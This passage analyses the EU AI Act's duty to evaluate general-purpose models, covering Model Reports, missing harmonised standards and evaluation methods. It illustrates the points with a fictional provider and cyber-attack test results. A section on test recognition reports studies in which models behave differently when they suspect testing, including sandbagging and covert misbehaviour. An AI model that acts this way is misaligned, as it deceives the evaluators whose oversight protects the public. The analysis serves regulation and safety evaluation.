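The provider records the whole process in a Model Report, which contains the evidence that the AI Office needs in order to judge an evaluation. It must explain in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also has to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation methods
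- comparisons with human performance, where these apply
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- any available reports from external evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality, or the reason why there was no such evaluator

The random samples are a useful check. If five of Halden's failed attempts showed the model stopping because of a software error, the AI Office could see that the 22% was too low. But five samples out of 50 could easily miss a fault that affected only a few attempts.

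The provider must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code doesn't require it to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must include the reasons for release, but not the detailed evaluation results. The model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees how the provider tested it.

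A provider must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must update sooner if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or because researchers have developed materially better evaluation methods. If Halden learned of a technique that doubled success rates on networks like its own, it could not wait until its next model to update the report.

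### When a provider can do less

The main exception is for "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose Halden later makes a smaller, cheaper version of its model. It can compare the new version with a "safe reference model", usually one that has already been through the full process. The new version qualifies for the exception on cyber offence if it meets three conditions:

1. Halden foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
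2. It scores no higher on suitable short benchmarks, both of general ability and of hacking ability. Halden may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. Halden knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Halden then does not need external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, Halden can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

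The exception makes sense, since the AI Office would learn little from a full investigation of a weaker copy. But it is generous in letting a model that was on the market before the Code's publication serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's process, provided that the provider knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

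A provider can also go without external evaluators if it cannot find any who are qualified. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. Without the outside company, Halden would have had only its own result of 22%, which was below its threshold, and it could have released the model without the filter unless it had widened its margin.

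Small and medium-sized companies may shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. A general exception also allows a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a risk.

### Does the Code leave too much to providers?

A second fictional company with an identical model and test results could follow the same steps and reach a different conclusion. If it set its third tier at 50% and its safety margin at ten points, the external result of 32% would be well below the line. It would report that the model had not reached the tier, while Halden would report that it had. The AI Office could challenge the second company's justification for its tier, but the Code contains no figure that would refute it.

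The main criticism of the Code is that it leaves providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* makes this criticism about biological risk, where results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Among other things, GovAI recommends that providers report in a standard format how much a model helps someone with dangerous biological work, and that they link each capability threshold to a named response. The criticism is not hostile to the Code, as one of the chapter's vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, comes from GovAI.

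Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, goes further. She argues that many decisions in an evaluation look technical but are really judgments about values, and that the Code does not make providers disclose them as such. She gives three examples:

- When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. This may overstate the model's ability, while the opposite rule may miss a real danger. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but says that OpenAI's published account does not distinguish it from a technical one.
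- OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. Better science could measure the loss more exactly, but could not settle how much loss is acceptable.
- Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed itself a few days later to having outside evaluators inside the company. Each decision was at the company's discretion.

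She proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where such judgments are unavoidable. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, a provider could decide as it liked but would have to state its decision and the principle behind it. The AI Office could then see where providers agree, which ones regularly differ from the rest, and why. Halden, for example, might have to state how it scored refusals, why it stopped improving the model's tools after the second attempt, and why its safety margin was five points.

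Martino Lena somewhat understates what the Code already requires. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and show these to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and each provider decides which of its decisions were "key". A common list of key decisions would address both problems. It would also make reports easier to compare, as GovAI wants.

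Defenders of the Code's flexibility usually argue that fixed tests would soon be outdated, which is also why the Act uses a moving standard. A fixed list would also discourage providers from inventing better tests, whereas the Code expressly encourages them to advance the state of the art. Martino Lena accepts much of this argument. She says it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast.

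The pace of research is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a weaker reason to leave everything else open. A standard form for reporting sample sizes, elicitation and safety margins would not go out of date each time a model improved. The pace of research also doesn't explain why each company should decide for itself how much risk to the public is acceptable. The taxonomy would still leave that decision to companies, and they might fill it in with stock phrases, but the AI Office could at least use it to see where to press for a better answer.

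### Revision and further guidance

The Code's chairs asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in the summer of 2027. In the autumn of 2026, Martino Lena and GovAI both referred to a revised Code as still to come. For now, the signatories have a Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office and meant to keep their application of the Code consistent.

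The Commission has begun to add guidance on particular points. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. It is relevant to who makes the choices described above, though it does not cover evaluation methods. One way to meet the commitment is to have risk assessment supported and monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. At Halden, that would keep the person responsible for the launch date from also deciding when testing was finished.

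In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the European Commission's AI Office invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. It wants to know what access these evaluators should have, who might grade them, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings.

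## What has happened to the harmonised standards?

No harmonised standard exists for the evaluation duty, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. The well-known delays to AI standards concern the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but they give the best indication of how long a standard for model evaluations would take.

### From request to Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission to the European standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. The request specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover.

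CEN and CENELEC draft their AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society apply to join through their national body. The committee decides by consensus, which in standard-setting means that no important group maintains a serious objection. The European Commission says its officials attend the meetings to check that drafts fit the Act, but do not write the drafts.

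artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* counts six steps in the whole process. After the request and the drafting comes a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments on the draft. A formal vote follows, and if the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which legal requirement.

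A European standard takes six years on average to develop. In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting this to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

AI models change much faster than standards. In July 2025 the Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. The following March, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as examples, and by the autumn Martino Lena was writing about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had replaced its leading model at least twice in about 15 months. At that rate, nine or ten successors would appear in the time it takes to make an average standard, though model names are a crude measure of progress.

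### The late standards are for high-risk systems

The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern AI systems and the companies that provide them, and none covers the evaluation of general-purpose models.

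CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 with a new deadline of August, which they also missed. These dates come from *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work and have it finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

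So far one standard has appeared. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, and the Parliament's research service dates its publication to October. The other standards were still in development at that point.

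EN 18286 took a little over three years from request to adoption, even though JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when the request arrived. Its subject, quality management, was probably one of the easier ones to standardise, because companies have used quality management standards for decades. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are only a few years old.

These delays helped persuade the legislators to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators did not postpone the evaluation duty, even though it has no harmonised standard either. One difference is that providers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice, while providers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable.

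### No request covers general-purpose models

The Parliament's research service says the Commission had issued no request for standards on general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission refers providers to the Code instead.

The Commission deliberately held off on standards for AI models, according to *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi’s (2025) report for the news service MLex. The Commission wanted to test the Code first and base any standards on that experience. Bertuzzi warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

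Without a request, there is no deadline, but the high-risk standards allow a rough estimate. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the committee worked as fast as it did on EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the first standard in about March 2030, and the Commission would then check it. If the standard took the average six years, it would arrive in 2033.

It is debatable whether the Commission is entitled to wait. Article 40(2), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires it to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. The words "as applicable" give the Commission some freedom, and trying out the Code first is a reasonable ground for delay, though it becomes less convincing the longer the delay lasts.

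The Digital Omnibus could have settled the matter, but it added nothing on general-purpose models. Its new instruction in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product law together.

### What a standard would change

Suppose a harmonised standard required at least 200 attempts in an automated hacking test, and Halden, the fictional provider, made only 50. Because standards are voluntary, this would be allowed, but Halden would have to show that 50 were enough. If it made 200, the AI Office would have to presume that the number was adequate unless the Office could prove otherwise.

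The extra attempts would also narrow the 95% confidence interval, from about 13–35% to about 17–28% if the success rate stayed at 22%. But Halden treats its third cyber tier as reached at 25%, which is inside both ranges, so following the standard would still not settle whether Halden's model has reached the tier.

The effect on the Code would depend largely on the annex that links each clause of a standard to the law. If the annex covered only hacking tests, signatories could keep using the Code for everything else, on the more sensible reading of Article 55(2). Article 56(8) also requires the AI Office to encourage revision of codes "in light of emerging standards". The simplest solution would be to revise the Code to refer to the standard for hacking tests and keep its own rules on the rest.

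A standard could go further and set the tier itself, for example at a 30% success rate. A technical committee would then be deciding how much risk the public should accept. The European Ombudsman has already pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights in the high-risk standards, as well as technical ones. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make this work more transparent.

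The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) argues more broadly that heavy reliance on harmonised standards risks shifting regulatory power to private actors. This risk would probably be greater for model evaluations than for high-risk systems. Few providers have systemic-risk duties, and those companies employ many of the people who know how to run the tests. A standards committee would need these people's expertise, but if they dominated it, they would be writing the rules for their own employers.

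### The fallbacks

The original Act gave the Commission three ways to manage without a harmonised standard. The Commission has used none of them for the evaluation duty, and one no longer exists.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, and adopt them by implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It has made no such request for general-purpose models, so it cannot use this power for them. The Omnibus amended the articles on either side of Article 41 but not Article 41 itself.

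*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would reform that system and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications.

Article 56(9) allows the Commission to lay down common rules for the duties on general-purpose models if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither condition has been met, since the Code received a positive assessment on 1 August 2025. However, the amended Article 56 still requires the Commission to monitor and evaluate codes regularly, so a later finding that the Code was inadequate could arguably allow the Commission to use this power. Common rules would also apply to providers that have not signed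 the Code, such as Meta.

**Formal approval of a code.** The Commission could originally approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. It never did this for the Code of Practice, which relied on the adequacy assessments alone, and the Omnibus has now deleted the power. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the legislators explain that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

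The deletion was slightly untidy. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one has been deleted. A recital to the Omnibus says that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which is about representatives of foreign companies. The drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2). A court would be unlikely to stop signatories from relying on the Code because of this mistake.

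### Is the duty too vague without a standard?

Bertuzzi says, with some justification, that companies face years of "legal limbo". A provider cannot look up how many attempts a test needs or how much effort it must put into elicitation. If the AI Office fined it for falling short, the provider could invoke the principle of legal certainty, under which people can be penalised only under a rule clear enough for them to know their obligations in advance.

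But the objection is weaker than it seems, because Article 55(2) already provides for a period without standards and some breaches would be obvious under any reading. A provider that did no adversarial testing, or kept no record of it, would violate the text of Article 55 whatever "state of the art" means. The Code adds more definite commitments for signatories, such as the five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

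A harmonised standard would also do more to protect providers than to help the AI Office prove a breach. Because standards are voluntary, a provider that departed from one would not automatically break the law, and the AI Office would still have to assess the provider's own method. Comparing that method with a standard would help in close cases. The lack of a standard mainly affects disputes about quality, such as whether Halden should have kept improving its model's tools after the second attempt.

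### Would a standard freeze immature methods?

The opposite worry is that a standard would arrive too early and commit Europe to methods that researchers will soon abandon. Before the Act became law, Pouget (2023), in *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, already questioned whether anyone understood AI well enough to write standards strict enough to protect consumers yet flexible enough to allow innovation.

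Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, that law needs stable categories. But she thinks AI research is going through the kind of upheaval that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described, in which a field's basic concepts can be overturned. The Act nevertheless treats "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" as settled concepts, and she warns that rules that "freeze categories too early" could leave Europe with an outdated framework. She would prefer provisional categories, regular revision and monitoring by experts from several disciplines.

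She criticises the Act's definitions, so the essay is weaker evidence against standards for testing than its title might suggest. "State of the art" is one of the few phrases in the Act that already works as she would like, because its meaning changes with the research. But her reasoning can be extended to a standard, which would tie the phrase to a fixed text.

Standards committees work by consensus, which favours methods that most experts already accept. That suits the high-risk rules, which refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, as the European Commission notes in its standardisation request. But Article 55 does not include the words "generally acknowledged", and the Code defines state of the art as going beyond best practice. A standard for model evaluations could therefore give a presumption of conformity to methods that fall short of the Code's definition. Those methods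 might also be several years old by the time the standard was published.

One possible answer is to standardise results instead of methods. The Commission's request describes harmonised standards as "performance-based". Such a standard might require testers to show that they drew out as much of a model's ability as a skilled attacker could, without specifying which tools to use. It would go out of date more slowly than one that prescribed methods. But a provider would again have to work out what counts as a skilled attacker and how to show that its testers had matched one, so it would gain less of the certainty it wanted from a standard.

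The case for waiting is therefore strongest for specific tasks and attack techniques. It is much weaker for matters such as statistics and record-keeping, on which experts already agree more widely. The Commission could request a standard on these matters now and leave specific tasks and attack techniques to the Code.

### International work that could feed a standard

Recent international work suggests a similar division. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a network of government AI institutes that also includes the EU, the United States, Japan and six other members. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, discussed how to evaluate AI agents, and completed its first guidance on best practice (AISI, 2026).

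The guidance itself, published by the network as NAAIMES (2026), leaves out three kinds of testing:

- red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses
- evaluations of agents that use tools or carry out long tasks
- assessments of a model's abilities by experts in a particular field

The document says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to more detailed work by METR and others. But Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing, and a realistic hacking test needs an agent. The network's first agreed text therefore leaves out some of the testing that a standard for the evaluation duty would most need to cover.

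AISI announced a further plan on 12 October 2026, after the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but is not seeking to impose requirements.

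The plan could save a European committee some time by letting it start from methods that developers had already tried. The plan's emphasis on risks during development may fit less easily into EU law, since Article 2(8) excludes at least some research and testing before release from the Act.

Some providers also want common standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. It also argues that the United States should lead, so the standards OpenAI prefers might not match the AI Act.

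European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit. Its October 2026 proposal would make it easier to use technical specifications from outside the European system and to let other organisations contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised. But outside standards and specifications do not always meet the Act's requirements. The Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within a company, did not match the Act. It asked CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard, which became EN 18286.

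## Can today's evaluation methods show what the law wants to know?

There is no harmonised standard, so providers have to take their evaluation methods from current research. A test helps them identify and reduce systemic risks only if it gives different results for dangerous and harmless models, and if the provider can explain what the difference means outside the test. Researchers can meet both conditions fairly well for hacking, but they still disagree about what to measure for manipulation and loss of control.

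### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked 194,955 benchmark questions to see how many test any of the risk factors listed in the Code. The list has 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking and self-replication, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to make up facts or resist human control.

The team read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks they report. It chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. It left out tests of pure coding or mathematical skill. MMLU, the largest of the six, has exam-style questions in 57 subjects and supplied 59% of all the questions. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%.

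There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers labelled a sample of 597 and checked how closely three language models matched their labels. Gemini-2.5-Flash came closest, so they used it to label the full set. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance (a question can have several labels). The researchers then grouped the labels under the Code's four compulsory risks:

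| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | What they mostly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Made-up facts and social bias; 642 test manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | General tendencies to cause harm or break the law; 17 test knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Tendency to break the law; 31 test hacking |
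| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human values (813), mostly through exam questions on ethical theory |

Three capabilities central to loss of control had no questions at all: evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research.

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is close to meaningless. Most of it comes from MMLU, where the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a made-up fact. Getting a question wrong is not manipulation. The total also adds up labels, so it can count a question more than once.

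The low figures should also be treated with some caution. Prandi and colleagues covered only public benchmarks, and they acknowledge that developers also commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic use a biosecurity benchmark, SecureBio, which is not among the six. The count of 17 questions on weapons therefore partly reflects which benchmarks they selected. About a fifth of the model's capability labels also did not match the experts', and a few wrong labels could noticeably change a count as small as 17. The zeros are more reliable, because the model found about three quarters of the capability labels that the experts had given and would probably not have missed a large group of questions.

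The "no questions" finding also applies only to these six benchmarks. AISI had already published RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers, in April 2025, and more public tests have appeared since. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, including items for each of the four risks. They say coverage is still uneven and that their index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

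The main conclusion of *Bench-2-CoP* therefore still holds, although the paper's figures are out of date. A provider that sent the AI Office only scores on popular benchmarks would be giving it almost no evidence on three of the four compulsory risks. Better coverage alone would not be enough, because even a test on the right subject can give misleading results.

### A low score may mean the testers stopped early

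A model works through a long task in steps. It tries something, reads the result and tries again, using tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each time. Testers cap the number of tokens to limit the cost. A model that reaches the cap before finishing is recorded as failing, even if another hour of work would have been enough to succeed.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, measured how much this matters. They gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow, let them submit answers repeatedly, and ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. They also used data from two earlier sets of cyber tests. The effect varied greatly:

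- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already allows large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.
- On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens.

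Models differed widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The hacking result matters most for the evaluation duty, because even with a large budget, AISI did not reach the limit of what the models could do. The techniques were also deliberately simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

A token budget that is ample for one generation of models can be too low for the next. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on earlier joint tests by government AI institutes and the European Commission, in which doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes on two sets of hacking challenges. But the tests covered only two openly released models, one of which often repeated failed steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues warn that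 the result may not hold for more capable models, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. A provider that keeps the same budget so that results stay comparable may therefore increasingly underestimate its models.

In a dispute over compliance, a single low score supports only the claim that the model failed within that budget. To show that a model lacks an ability, a provider would have to show that its success rate had stopped rising, or that the attackers in its scenario lacked the resources to continue. The Code allows the second argument because it ties the minimum level of elicitation to those attackers. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results as a curve across budgets instead of one number. This would take little extra work, since a provider can calculate the curve up to its cap from records it already has. Halden, the fictional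 provider, could use such a curve to show whether its 22% score was still rising when it stopped testing.

### Models that can recognise a test

Tests often look different from ordinary use. If a model can tell them apart, it may behave more carefully in the test than it would with real users. It might also behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or it might deliberately underperform. In each case, the test results don't reliably show how the model behaves on the market, which is what matters under the law.

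Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rank the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

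This measures what models can do when somebody asks them. It does not show that they think about the question unprompted, or that they act on the answer. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. In some openly available models, adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most a small effect on answers.
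- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found a causal effect. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they introduced reasoning about being tested, it decreased.
- *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. But its authors see no systematic influence on outcomes, and the model may simply have been more suspicious of some tasks than others.

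Models have thus been shown to recognize tests, but how this affects any particular result is usually unknown. This weakens evidence about tendencies more than evidence about abilities. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so, even if it knew the network was not real. Refusing to deceive testers is much weaker evidence of how a model tends to behave, because it may have refused only because it recognized the test.

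A provider that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests to call a risk acceptable under Article 55(1)(b) therefore needs other evidence, such as monitoring of real use. Li and colleagues suggest that evaluators report, with each result, how recognisable the test is. Neither the Act nor the Code limits how recognisable a test may be, so the AI Office would have to judge how much weight to give results from a recognisable test.

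### Tests that top out

Researchers call a test saturated once the best models solve nearly every task in it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the statistical uncertainty in those scores. It found that 29 no longer reliably separated the leading models.

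Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those experts put together lasted longer. Keeping the questions secret did not appear to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure.

The problem now affects tests of dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber test suites. The models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, but a higher cap could hardly have raised their scores, which were already near the maximum. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University that tests which should have been challenging for years are now saturated in months.

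A saturated test can still be useful. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was valid, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. If the task is dangerous, a regulator needs to know that, and a provider whose model scores 98% on realistic break-ins should assume that the model has reached the corresponding risk tier. But the provider then has to say how much more the model can do, which a saturated test can't measure.

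Saturated benchmarks create a weakness in the Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, which must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks. Suppose Halden's old and new models both solve 98% of a set of hacking exercises. The new model formally meets the condition, even if it can break into networks that the old one could not. If the AI Office noticed that both scores were at the ceiling, it could reply that the benchmark is not "suitable". That reply would have support from Mougan and colleagues, who expect an evaluation to detect meaningful changes in performance.

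### From a test task to real harm

No laboratory test directly measures the effects on people and the EU market that make a risk systemic. *The Evaluation Differential* divides the problem into three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the intended property, such as hacking skill rather than memory of published solutions. Ecological validity is whether the test conditions resemble real use. Inference validity is whether the conclusion follows from the result.

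AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, are among the more realistic tests available. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. In Halden's hospital scenario, the criminals would first have to get in, and security staff might notice them. AISI's result is therefore good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack once inside, but weak evidence about how often it would succeed against a defended hospital. The model also made only 10 attempts and succeeded in 6, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 31% to 83%.

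The test conditions can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In a range, the model works alone, while a real criminal with some experience could correct its mistakes. The two differences affect the score in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

Narrower tests provide even less of the information the law requires. ExploitGym, for example, tests one step of a cyberattack in depth. In each of its 898 cases, it gives a model an input that triggers a software flaw and asks the model to turn it into a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares the main benchmarks of this kind, concludes that they help define what it means for a model to be capable of cyberattacks but do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous cyberattacks.

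The separate duty to assess risks, in point (b) of Article 55(1), requires providers to close this gap. A provider that goes from "the model solved 60% of tasks" to "the risk is moderate" has to explain its assumptions, such as how many criminals would use the model, what access they would start with and how well their targets defend themselves. The AI Office can challenge each of those assumptions even if it accepts the score.

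Readers of evaluation results easily miss what a score does not represent. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Results that depend on the set-up

Testers make dozens of small decisions, including how to word the task, which tools to provide, how many attempts to allow and how randomly the model chooses its words. These decisions and testers' mistakes can change a score even when the model stays the same.

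The joint exercise by the AI institutes studied such effects. In its cyber part, Seah and colleagues ran two models on two sets of hacking challenges, usually ten times per task, and varied one setting at a time. Removing a single tool or changing the prompt made little difference overall. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, mattered more. One model's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other model was much less sensitive.

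Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one case, the instructions referred to a file by the wrong name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A model could often find a way around a fault, so the faults did not always cause the failure, but Seah and colleagues say they may have made the success rates too low.

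A single attempt would also have been misleading, because on one of the two sets, each model solved about half of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Results can also vary by language. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, one model behaved safely in 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. The EU has 24 official languages, so English-only results may not reflect the risk across the EU.

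How results are combined can have an even larger effect. Emmerson and colleagues tested each item in several versions, by rewording it, asking the model to reconsider or placing the request in a realistic work setting. They scored each model both by its average across the versions and by its worst response to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of several varying results is always below their average. But the setting also changed how models compared. On the original questions, Qwen 3.7 Flash and GLM 5 scored about 81 and 80 out of 100. In the realistic work settings, GLM 5 rose to 86 and Qwen 3.7 Flash fell to 64.

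The worst-case score is more relevant when an attacker can rephrase a request until it works, while the average better describes ordinary use. A provider should choose the method that fits its scenario and state which one it used, because the AI Office can learn very little from a score without knowing the set-up.

Mistakes in the set-up, such as a wrong file name, would also be among the easier breaches to prove, because experts would not dispute them as they might dispute whether a token budget was state of the art. A provider that counted the model's resulting failures as evidence of safety would struggle to defend its test as rigorous. The difficulty is finding the mistake, which usually requires reading records of the failed attempts.

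### How the four risks compare

These problems affect some of the four compulsory risks more than others. Evaluation is easiest where a computer can check whether the model succeeded, where testers can safely try the dangerous task itself, and where experts agree on what the harm would look like.

**Cyber offence** comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Testers can score a model by whether it captures a hidden file, and they can have it attack a practice network without harming anyone. Several organisations have built large sets of tasks, from short puzzles to complete networks. Experts largely agree on what counts as a successful attack, but they still disagree about how results transfer to defended systems, and tests become outdated quickly. If the AI Office argued that a provider's method was behind the state of the art, its case would be strongest in this area.

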